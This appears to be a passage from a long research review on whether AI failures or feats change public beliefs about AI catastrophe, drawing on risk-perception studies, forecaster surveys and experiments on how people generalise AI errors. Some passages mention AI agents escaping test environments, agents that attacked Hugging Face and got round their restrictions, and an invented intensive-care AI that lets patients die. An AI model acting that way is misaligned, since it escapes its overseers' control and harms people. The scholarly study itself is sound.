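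But a warning shot would not guarantee a good response. Governments might panic, pass a badly designed law or blame the wrong cause. This is the case for drafting policies in advance and agreeing which events would trigger them, before anyone has a particular accident to excuse or exploit. Preparation has its own risk, because people who hope an incident will prove them right may exaggerate an ambiguous one.

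Other people worried about AI reject the idea that the world needs a warning shot. They point out that concern was already growing without a disaster, and that a single AI incident could kill everyone. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, and might do the same with AI if they understood the danger. Critics reply that most people form beliefs emotionally, and that something they can see will move them more than an abstract prediction.

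Those who expect warning shots to work agree with Branwen that the early attempts will be clumsy. But Branwen expects people to laugh at a clumsy threat and then grow used to it, while the case for warning shots depends on people asking what a more skilful system would do. Lawmakers did ask that after the Hugging Face attack, but its agents were skilful enough to break into a company, so it is a poor test of how people would react to a clumsy failure.

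### Familiarity and usefulness

On this view, successes reassure people mostly through ordinary use. Kasperson and colleagues noted that direct experience can make a hazard such as driving seem manageable, though experience of floods or tornadoes can alarm people. In early American studies of perceived risk, people judged X-rays more familiar, less dreadful and less risky than nuclear power. Both involve radiation, but many people had had an X-ray without harm, while few had visited a reactor.

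People may see useful technologies as safer because they judge both the risks and the benefits of something by how they feel about it overall, a mental shortcut that Slovic (2010) calls the "affect heuristic" in *The Psychology of Risk*. The psychologist Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this by telling people about only the risks or only the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. People who learned that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had learned nothing new about it.

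By the same reasoning, a chatbot that helps someone with their tax return, or a medical discovery made with AI, could make AI in general seem safer. People who use AI without incident also get feedback that people who avoid it never do. However, people who already feel safe with AI are probably more willing to use it, so a finding that regular users worry less would not show that use had reassured them. Experience with a chatbot that answers questions is also weak evidence about the safety of an autonomous agent with access to a company's network.

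Nor does reassurance have to be accurate. Most car journeys end safely, which helps to explain why so many people drove without seat belts.

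## The view that people discount both

People may discount both AI's successes and its failures, giving them little or no weight in judging a risk, because they fit each event to what they already think. When an agent escapes its test environment, someone who distrusts AI companies feels that their distrust is justified, while someone who likes the companies' products notices that staff found and fixed the problem. If most people discount demonstrations, a typical person who starts with a 5% estimate of catastrophe will stay close to 5% after an AI proves a theorem, makes a blunder or breaks into a computer system.

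Discounting an event can be reasonable, because an event is evidence for a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI companies cannot control their systems. If an AI system is twice as likely to escape when companies lack control, hearing of an escape should raise that figure to about 18%. But if they think an occasional escape would happen either way, because all software goes wrong sometimes, the figure should stay at 10%. Someone who has already read a hundred stories about misbehaving chatbots learns little from another.

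Beliefs about catastrophe may also depend on things a demonstration does not address, such as trust in the people in charge. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 undergraduates at a school near a nuclear plant. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were equally knowledgeable about it, but supporters put more trust in information from government and industry and were more confident that officials would protect the public. A single survey can't show whether trust made the students support nuclear power or supporting it made them more trusting. Politics may matter in a similar way for AI, since American liberals already worry more than conservatives about AI ending humanity.

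### One accident, two lessons

In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (1991), the psychologist Scott Plous had supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns that had stopped short of catastrophe. The two groups drew opposite lessons, with supporters focusing on the safeguards that had worked and opponents on the fact that the breakdowns had happened at all.

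Both readings are selective but not absurd, because a contained accident provides two pieces of evidence: the breakdown and its containment. For example, a supporter might see a 20% chance that a technology is unsafe, and an opponent an 80% chance. If an unsafe technology is twice as likely to break down as a safe one, and its safeguards are half as likely to contain the breakdown, anyone who weighs both facts will not change their mind. But a supporter who notices only that the safeguards worked will lower their estimate to 11%, and an opponent who notices only the breakdown will raise theirs to 89%.

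The average across supporters and opponents was 50% before the accident and is still 50% after it, so a poll of equal numbers of each would show no change, although everyone had moved. Opposite reactions from different people can keep a poll flat, just as offsetting beliefs within one person can. To detect these opposite reactions, pollsters would have to interview the same people before and after an event.

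Commentators split in much the same way over Sydney and the Hugging Face attack. But they had all thought about AI beforehand, so their reactions may not indicate how people who had not would respond.

Institutions can discount failures too. The 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan might have disproved experts' long-standing assurances that nuclear power is safe, and Downer's *In the shadow of Tomioka* examines why they did not. The claims that meltdowns will not occur and that nuclear accidents are tolerable persisted in public discussion after the disaster. Downer argues that the explanations people gave for Fukushima were misleading and protected the credibility of the wider industry. He studies what experts and officials said, so his work is weaker evidence about what the public believed.

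### How much of the asymmetry survives

If people fit events to their existing views, some of the evidence that failures count for more than successes may have another explanation. In Slovic's experiment, students gave bad news about a nuclear plant more weight than good news. But people who already distrust a technology will give more weight to bad news because it fits their view.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose nobody is especially sensitive to bad news, and everyone rates news that fits their view at 5 on Slovic's seven-point scale and news that doesn't at 3. If three-quarters of the participants oppose the technology and the rest support it, bad news will score 4.5 on average and good news 3.5, a gap that comes entirely from the study having more opponents than supporters.

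Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which the British public mostly disliked. Negative events affected trust more than positive ones, as Slovic had found, but people also tended to interpret events in line with the attitudes they already held. Similarly, White and colleagues had reported in 2003 that people put more trust in messages about a risk when the messages matched their prior attitudes.

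The asymmetry therefore describes the average person in these studies, but it does not apply equally to everyone. A committed supporter may dismiss an accident that confirms an opponent's fears. The asymmetry should matter most for people with no firm view, who have no existing attitude to fit the event to. Many people may be in that position on AI, including some who chose the middle answer in Pew's June survey, though others may have chosen it because they hold firm but mixed opinions.

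### What a warning shot would have to do

Some people who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence now argue against waiting for a warning shot, even though they have reason to hope one would work. They say an event would have to meet several conditions at once before it led to effective action.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Timely | The event comes while there is still time to prevent something worse |
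| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to give people a shared moment of alarm |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people already thought plausible |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did |
| Backlash | People turn against AI development rather than calling for more of it |
| Response ready | Well-placed advocates already have a workable policy |

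A cyberattack on power, water or fuel supplies seems to be a strong candidate. It could easily come early, since attackers have done this kind of thing without AI. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. AI agents can now do much of the work. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking operation in which an agent had carried out most of the steps, and in 2025 and 2026 attackers used AI coding agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies.

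Cyberattacks could also be visceral. In 2021 criminals held the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, to ransom. The company shut the pipeline, and panicked drivers queued to buy petrol. The attackers never touched the pipeline's controls and caused no physical damage. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community. People seem to notice attacks that disrupt their own lives, regardless of the skill involved.

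The other conditions are harder to meet. If attacks become slightly worse each year, there may be no single shocking moment. Few people would be surprised, because experts and filmmakers have warned of such attacks for years. An attack would need to be unusually severe, or the AI's part in it unusually impressive, to change many minds.

It may also be unclear whether AI was responsible. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and nobody has confirmed what part AI played. Investigators can sometimes tell from how quickly the attackers changed their code, or from the records of the company that supplied the model, but by then the public may have lost interest.

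Backlash is probably the weakest point. Anthropic has defended its decision to keep releasing models that hackers can misuse by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defending against hackers. A frightened public might accept this argument and want more AI. If a hostile country were behind the attack, people would probably be angry at that country instead of at AI companies.

These conditions are reasoned guesses that nobody has tested against a large number of past disasters. They also set a higher bar than a change in perceived risk, so they explain why an alarming event might fail to change policy better than why it might fail to change beliefs. People might conclude from an attack that AI is very dangerous and still want their own country to build it faster, as many Americans wanted to build rockets after Sputnik.

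The Hugging Face attack is a mixed case. It was sudden, OpenAI's admission left no doubt that AI was responsible, and lawmakers proposed bills within days. But it did not disrupt ordinary people's lives, and the industry's response included promises of better security.

### Learning what an event means

Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that events persuade only people who already know what such events would mean. In one scenario they invented, an AI system that runs intensive-care machines decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients died, and thousands die. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, and another a faulty software update. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story, and they worry less about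 the next case because it sounds familiar.

The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 affected one of these campaigners very differently. The campaigner knew the linguistic debates about whether a machine could ever master human language, and took seeing one do so as a sign that far more powerful AI might arrive much sooner than expected. Within months, the campaigner had left a job in another field and was running a campaign group. The launch was decisive only because the campaigner had already been thinking about these questions for years.

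Even experts may not agree in advance on what would alarm them. Many people working on AI safety had treated the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, as an important threshold. When chatbots began to pass versions of it, much of the discussion was about whether the tests were done properly. Campaigners conclude that the public needs a general understanding of AI risk rather than a list of specific predictions, because nobody knows what form the first serious incident will take.

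This argument is convenient for campaigners, who would want to educate the public anyway, but that does not make it wrong. A stronger objection is that ChatGPT also prompted a burst of policymaking by politicians who had no such background. Preparation can also make people more dismissive, since a reader who has learned that chatbots merely predict the next word already has a reason to discount the next chatbot that behaves like Sydney.

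### What forecasters said would change their minds

One way to measure discounting is to ask people how much an event would change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023, in a project with people who strongly disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events. The worried group were subject experts recommended by the project's funder and the wider effective altruism community.

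Over eight weeks the participants read background material, discussed it online and argued on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worrier 31. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they failed to agree.

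Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants what they would think if particular events happened by 2030. The table gives the median estimates of catastrophe for some of these events. The researchers calculated the "if not" figures from the participants' other answers.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if not | Sceptics, if so | Worriers, if not | Worriers, if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 0.10% | 0.25% | 22% | 32% |
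| Two AI disasters, the second much larger (ten-minute forecast) | 0.10% | 0.32% | 23% | 37% |
| Two AI disasters, the second much larger (forecast of an hour or more) | 0.10% | 1.3% | 23% | 17% |
| AI is behind most of the worst cyberattacks, and a breach kills or injures 100 people | 0.10% | 0.12% | 21% | 21% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 0.10% | 0.12% | 24% | 20% |

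A disaster that killed more than 10,000 people would raise the sceptics' estimate from one in 1,000 to one in 400. This can fairly be called discounting, because they would still think catastrophe very unlikely and would probably answer an ordinary poll the same way as before. But their estimate would be two and a half times as high, a larger proportional rise than the worriers'. Both groups said that a deadly failure would alarm them, which goes against the idea that failures reassure people.

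Consistency partly explains why the changes are small. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% who thought there was more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% would already have to be above 0.1%. The sceptics could therefore expect a large change only from an event they thought very unlikely, and they gave the disaster in the first row a 3% chance, compared with 17% among the worriers.

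Two disasters would move the sceptics a lot, to 1.3%. When the worriers thought for longer, their median fell to 17%, below where it would be without the disasters. They probably expected so many deaths to force governments to act. But after the two disasters, one worrier put the chance of extinction at 90% and another at 6%. An event can make people think both that AI is more dangerous and that humanity is more likely to survive it.

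The mathematical event has now happened. The list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and the unsolved problems David Hilbert set out in 1900, and the Riemann hypothesis belongs to both. The forecasters had predicted that such a feat would barely change the sceptics' views and slightly reassure the worriers. Their prediction is consistent with Patel's change of mind, which was about when powerful AI would arrive.

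The answers about cyberattacks are consistent with the doubts that cyberattacks would serve as warning shots. Even a very harmful wave of AI-assisted hacking would not change the median worrier's estimate.

Other people's opinions would affect both groups more than most events. If the typical superforecaster came to see at least a 5% risk of extinction, the median sceptic would move to 1%. If three of five well-known AI safety researchers halved their own estimates, the median worrier would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic would not move. Rosenberg and colleagues think opinions have this effect mainly because a trusted person's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared. If the same is true of the wider public, people's views may depend more on who interprets an incident than on the incident itself.

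Twenty-two people who spent weeks on the subject are not typical, and their answers are guesses about how they would react. Some of these guesses proved wrong during the project. The worriers mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three of the six who became less worried during those weeks cited growing attention from policymakers and the public. Real events may move people more than they expect. The two groups also agreed more than the figures suggest, since many sceptics thought their own low estimates were worryingly high, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

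### Hazards on which opinion did move

Public alarm sometimes spreads quickly, which could not happen if people always fitted events to their existing beliefs. In 1989 an American television programme reported that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, might cause cancer. Shoppers stopped buying apples, some schools took them off the menu, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food within months. A decade earlier, the discovery of chemical waste beneath the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State had helped bring about a federal law on cleaning up toxic sites.

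People often judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example. Each frightened person gives others another example, and anyone with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Alarm can grow this way even when the danger is small, as critics of both scares believe it was.

Most Americans had no opinion about Alar before 1989, so they had no established view to protect. Plous's participants already supported or opposed the technology they read about. This difference suggests that people discount events most on subjects where they have taken sides, and that an event could still change the views of the many people who have never thought much about AI catastrophe. Such an event might have less effect as the subject becomes more familiar and more political.

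Opinion can also change a great deal on a subject where people took sides long ago. Bisconti's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, from a firm that has done polling for the nuclear industry, reported that 57% of Americans rated nuclear plants as highly safe in 2021 and only 19% rated their safety low. It called this a "sea change". People came to feel safer over a period that included the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

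## What people conclude about AI's abilities from an error or a feat

The view that AI failures reassure people depends on the idea that a blunder changes what they think AI can do. Someone who hears that a chatbot miscounted the letters in "strawberry" might decide that AI is weak in general, or only that it is bad at spelling. If most people draw the narrower conclusion, the blunder gives them little reason to worry less about catastrophe. Several experiments have tested how broadly people generalize by showing them an AI system's successes or failures and asking what else they expect from it.

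### Projecting human difficulty onto machines

People often judge each other's abilities from very little evidence, and this works fairly well. An adult who can't halve 30 is unlikely to be good at calculus, and one who can solve a calculus problem can surely halve 30. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people judge AI the same way, a habit they call "human projection".

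Their model has two parts. The first is the assumption that a system has a single level of ability within a field such as mathematics. A more able system solves more problems, and any system solves fewer problems as they get harder. So failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one.

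The second part concerns what counts as hard. People know roughly how hard a problem is for other people, but not how hard it is for a machine, so they fill the gap with what they know:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

λ ranges from 0, for someone who does not project human difficulty onto AI at all, to 1, for someone who assumes that exactly the same tasks are hard for AI and for people.

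A single mistake can matter a lot to someone who fully projects human ideas of difficulty onto AI. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects a strong one to fail an easy task 2% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. The table adds invented figures for a very hard task.

| What the observer sees | Chance of this if strong | Chance of this if weak | New chance that the system is strong |
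|---|---|---|---|
| It fails an easy task | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| It completes an easy task | 98% | 70% | 58% |
| It completes a very hard task | 60% | 3% | 95% |
| It fails a very hard task | 40% | 97% | 29% |

If an observer assumes that strong systems fail an easy task 2% of the time and weak systems 30% of the time, one failure cuts the estimated chance that a system is strong from 50% to about 6%. The observer would then need to see about eight easy successes in a row to return to 50%. These results depend on the assumed failure rates. If strong and weak systems fail easy tasks equally often, the estimate should stay at 50% after a failure.

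Someone who sees the same system fail the easy task and complete the very hard one ends up at about 57%, close to where they started. The two results are evidence that a single scale of ability does not suit this system, though the person may feel they have learned nothing. A newspaper reader who knows about both the strawberry mistake and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in much the same position.

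### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested their model with 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They gave the questions to adults online and measured each question's difficulty for humans by the share who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for the average person. Unlike people, it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everyone got right, so a mistake on an easy question was no more informative about its general accuracy than a mistake on a hard one.

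In a December 2023 experiment, 911 people predicted which questions ChatGPT had answered correctly, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Both groups could earn small bonuses for accurate predictions. On average, the first group gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of being right, which was very close to its actual accuracy. They put the chance at about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, but they misjudged which questions it would get wrong.

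People also have high expectations of AI outside mathematics. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how another person or an AI system had done. People who received no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher than they did, and another person only 0.8 points higher. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic. If people expect a machine to be good at everything, a mistake on an easy question will surprise them, and surprising evidence should change their minds most.

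Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard question. They then showed each person a right or wrong answer ChatGPT had given to a different question, which was either very easy or very hard, and asked for the estimate again. As their model predicts, a wrong answer to an easy question lowered estimates more than a wrong answer to a hard one, and a right answer to a hard question raised them more than a right answer to an easy one.

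The difficulty of the question mattered about twice as much after a success as after a failure. Solving one of the hardest questions raised people's expectations by an estimated 13 percentage points more than solving one of the easiest. Failing one of the easiest lowered them by an estimated 5 points more than failing one of the hardest.

This result does not show that feats generally affect people more than blunders. Participants were predicting how the AI would do on a hard question, and they may have considered another hard question a better guide than an easy one. That would strengthen the effect of a hard success and weaken that of an easy mistake. A test covering a wide range of tasks might have found a larger effect of blunders.

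### All or nothing

People who project should also struggle to believe that a system is better than humans at hard tasks and worse at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in August 2024 with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use a person for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

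Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then chose who should handle a final batch of each type of problem. For half the participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The other half saw the same AI described as a "black box" with no human features.

Even after all that practice, 34% of the people who worked with Morgan gave it both types of problem, compared with 15% of those who worked with the black box. With Morgan, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% with the black box. This sample had only 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed that fewer people gave both types to the black box, but not that more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in the earlier sample had not realised which problems were harder for humans, so they labelled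 the two types "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample.

Most people encounter AI in a form much more like Morgan than the black box. Chatbots have names, write in the first person and apologise for their mistakes. If human-like features encourage projection, they may make both feats and blunders seem more revealing than they are. Readers might overestimate what Claude can do on other tasks after the Riemann story, or underestimate it after a story about a silly mistake.

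### Strange answers to parents

The same researchers then studied real behaviour with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey chooses from a stock of answers that people have checked, so its advice is usually sound. It goes wrong when it misunderstands a question and gives a good answer to a different one.

Some of these mistakes look more human than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, a reply about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misunderstood the question that way. A reply about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real conversations like these, in which parents had rated the two answers as equally unhelpful but one as a more reasonable misunderstanding.

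In one experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw a chatbot give three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings for half the parents and strange ones for the other half. Strange mistakes lowered expectations of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and lowered trust by 75% more. At the end, parents could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who had seen strange ones.

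Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used the chatbot. Because these numbers are so small, they are much weaker evidence than the choice of link. The experiment is still a good guide to how people react to absurd answers in the news, because the answer's absurdity had an effect beyond that of its being useless.

Most users know almost nothing about how an AI system works, so human difficulty is a sensible starting point for judging what it can do, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not call people foolish for using it. Someone who learned about each task separately would avoid the error but would need far more experience to learn anything.

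### When easy mistakes did not reduce use

A preregistered experiment seems to contradict this. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

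Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this method, the best bid is exactly what a participant thinks using the tool is worth, so someone who thinks it has a 50% chance of success should bid 25 cents.

The average bid fell as the number of mistakes rose, from 27 cents after one mistake to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The type of mistake mattered much less than the number. Bids averaged 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on hard ones, a gap too small to rule out chance.

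The two sets of results may differ partly because Anthis and colleagues measured use, while Dreyfuss and Raux found their clearest effects on expectations. People may think less of a tool and still find it worth a few cents. Anthis and colleagues also asked about expectations before and after the experiment, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", and found that easy mistakes lowered people's opinion of AI slightly more than hard ones did.

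The pattern of mistakes was also easy to learn. Participants saw ten examples in order of difficulty, with all the failures at one end, and then a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool whose strengths differ from their own as long as they can tell where it will fail, as with a calculator that does arithmetic very well but can't hold a conversation. In the mathematics experiment on beliefs, people saw a single answer and had to guess the rest. News stories are more like that experiment, because a reader usually learns of one spectacular mistake without learning what else the system got right or wrong.

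Prior knowledge of AI may also matter. Among people who saw five mistakes and rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw it fail on hard ones. People who read or watched more about AI showed no such difference. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. But it suggests that by 2026 many people had already heard that AI makes silly mistakes and had stopped finding them informative, as the view that people discount demonstrations would predict.

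The two sets of results are also closer than they look. After failures, Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates imply a gap of about 5 percentage points between easy and hard mistakes, which is worth 2.5 cents on a 50-cent reward. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The bids also suggest that people underreacted to failure in general. If participants had expected the tool to work as often for them as in the demonstration, they would have bid up to 45 cents after one mistake and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Their actual bids fell by 6 cents. However, some participants may have bid low from the start because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted their ability to write them.

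### From one AI system to all of them

Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can also reduce people's confidence in it, even when it is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues studied people choosing between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. People who did not know how well either performed had no preference. After seeing both make mistakes, people lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the person. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that this happened even when people had watched the algorithm do better than the person.

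Dietvorst and colleagues measured what people thought of the algorithm that had failed, but for public opinion it matters more whether people also blame other AI systems. Across 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung found in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023) that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people.

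In one study, 205 people read a version of a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state cut from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely a different algorithm or a different person was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

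Longoni and colleagues traced the effect to a belief that algorithms are much alike. In another study, 403 people read about mistakes in unemployment benefits in Michigan and answered questions about Arkansas. Some also read that the algorithms, or the people, in different states had very little in common. A third study, of 304 people, concerned disability benefits and included a version in which the second algorithm only assisted a person, who made the final decision.

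| What participants read | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits, no further details | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a note that the algorithms or people differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, no further details | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, with a person overseeing the second algorithm | 4.30 | not applicable |

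The note about differences removed nearly all of the gap, and human oversight removed all of it. Knowledge of AI did not help. In another of the studies, people who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised just as much as those who scored badly, and a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology showed the same effect.

All of these comparisons were between an algorithm's failure and a person's, so they do not show how much participants would have distrusted the second algorithm if they had read about no failure. The differences were also modest, usually between half a point and a point on a seven-point scale.

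If people generalize from control failures in the same way, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would count against every company's AI, and rivals would have a reason to tell the public that their own models are built differently. Human oversight reassured participants, but it would probably not reassure people about agents that get round their restrictions, because those agents have escaped it. Both predictions are guesses, since Longoni and colleagues studied faulty calculations, not this more alarming kind of failure.

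Vafa and colleagues (2024), whose work Dreyfuss and Raux discuss, found that people used an AI system's performance in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature. A miscounted letter may therefore lower someone's opinion of a chatbot's spelling or arithmetic without changing their opinion of its ability to hack a computer. This weakens the view that blunders reassure people, because the abilities that make catastrophe imaginable have little to do with spelling.

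### Which failures people notice

Failures can only change people's minds if people notice them. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about an invented chatbot called Waso. Each participant considered one of 24 scenarios, which together covered 12 kinds of failure. In one, Waso claims that no African country has a name beginning with K, although Kenya does. In another, it answers a question about current events by reproducing long passages from a paywalled news article.

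People were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that start earlier, in decisions about what data to collect or when to release a product. The country question is an example of the first kind and the paywalled article is an example of the second, since a reader may find the long passages useful and not notice a failure.

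Li and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary use teaches people mainly about competence failures rather than control failures, though the researchers did not set out to compare the two. A user can check a wrong fact, but can rarely see whether a company tested a model properly or why an agent behaved as it did. Users also miss some wrong answers. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites research from 2026 in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

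Failures by agents may be harder to spot than wrong answers, because an agent can do something unwanted while its user is not watching. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studies such failures with a questionnaire on five ways an agent can violate a user's expectations. Respondents say how easy each failure would be to notice and how likely they would be to give an agent similar work again.

### Ability, trust and fear

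Participants in these experiments predicted whether an AI system would answer correctly, said how much they trusted it, or chose whether to use it. Nobody had to say whether AI might kill a large number of people or escape human control. In the model that multiplies the chance of powerful AI by the chance of disaster if it arrives, the results bear mainly on people's estimate of the first, and only indirectly, because the questions were about existing systems. A person can think that ChatGPT is bad at arithmetic and still expect its successors to be extremely powerful in ten years.

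Trust ratings are especially hard to interpret as a measure of fear. In another of Longoni and colleagues' studies, people read that either an algorithm or a person had failed while a police department was using them to monitor and prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust another department that used the same kind of monitor. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person. A low rating for the algorithm could come from someone who thinks it is too stupid to be dangerous or from someone who thinks it is dangerous because officials would rely on it anyway.

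The closest experiment to the second belief, about whether powerful AI would be dangerous, tested how well people predict an AI's preferences rather than its abilities. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had people make choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, then predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had, and those with more AI experience were no more accurate.

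People seem to project their preferences onto AI as well as their sense of what is difficult. If they assume that an AI system wants roughly what they want, they have little reason to fear a more capable one, and a feat such as proving the Riemann hypothesis could raise their opinion of AI's abilities without alarming them. A control failure would surprise them more, because it is evidence against that assumption. But He and colleagues asked about modest economic decisions, and people may not make the same assumption about an AI system that could act without their permission.

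## Whether messages about AI change beliefs about catastrophe

Seeing an AI system make mistakes changes how well people expect it to perform, but doesn't necessarily change their beliefs about extinction. A few researchers have asked people directly about catastrophe, usually before and after giving them something to read or watch. Most of these messages were warnings, in the form of headlines, arguments, articles and one public lecture. The results show how easily beliefs about catastrophe change, but they are only indirect evidence of how an AI success or failure would affect those beliefs.

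### Warnings in the news

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI escaping human control and threatening humanity. Others saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none at all. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so they differed in topic but not in writing quality.

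The doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. An average rise of 0.25 points would result if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest did not change. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points. Relative to the length of the scale, that is little more than half as large, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

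Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, but a person can think AI is capable of wiping out humanity while doubting that it ever will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. The increases they describe are all in perceived capability. In the model that multiplies the chance of powerful AI by the chance of disaster if it arrives, perceived capability is closer to the first factor than the second.

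Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, as some critics fear. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third and larger experiment did not replicate this. Participants generally thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, treats this as evidence about individuals but notes that extinction warnings could still affect funding or what regulators pay attention to.

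An earlier study for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of such risks, found a bigger change with a weaker design. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) surveyed 500 people before and after they read an article or watched a video, such as a warning from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. But everyone received a warning, so the study cannot separate the warning's effect from that of answering the same question twice.

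### Arguments and counterarguments

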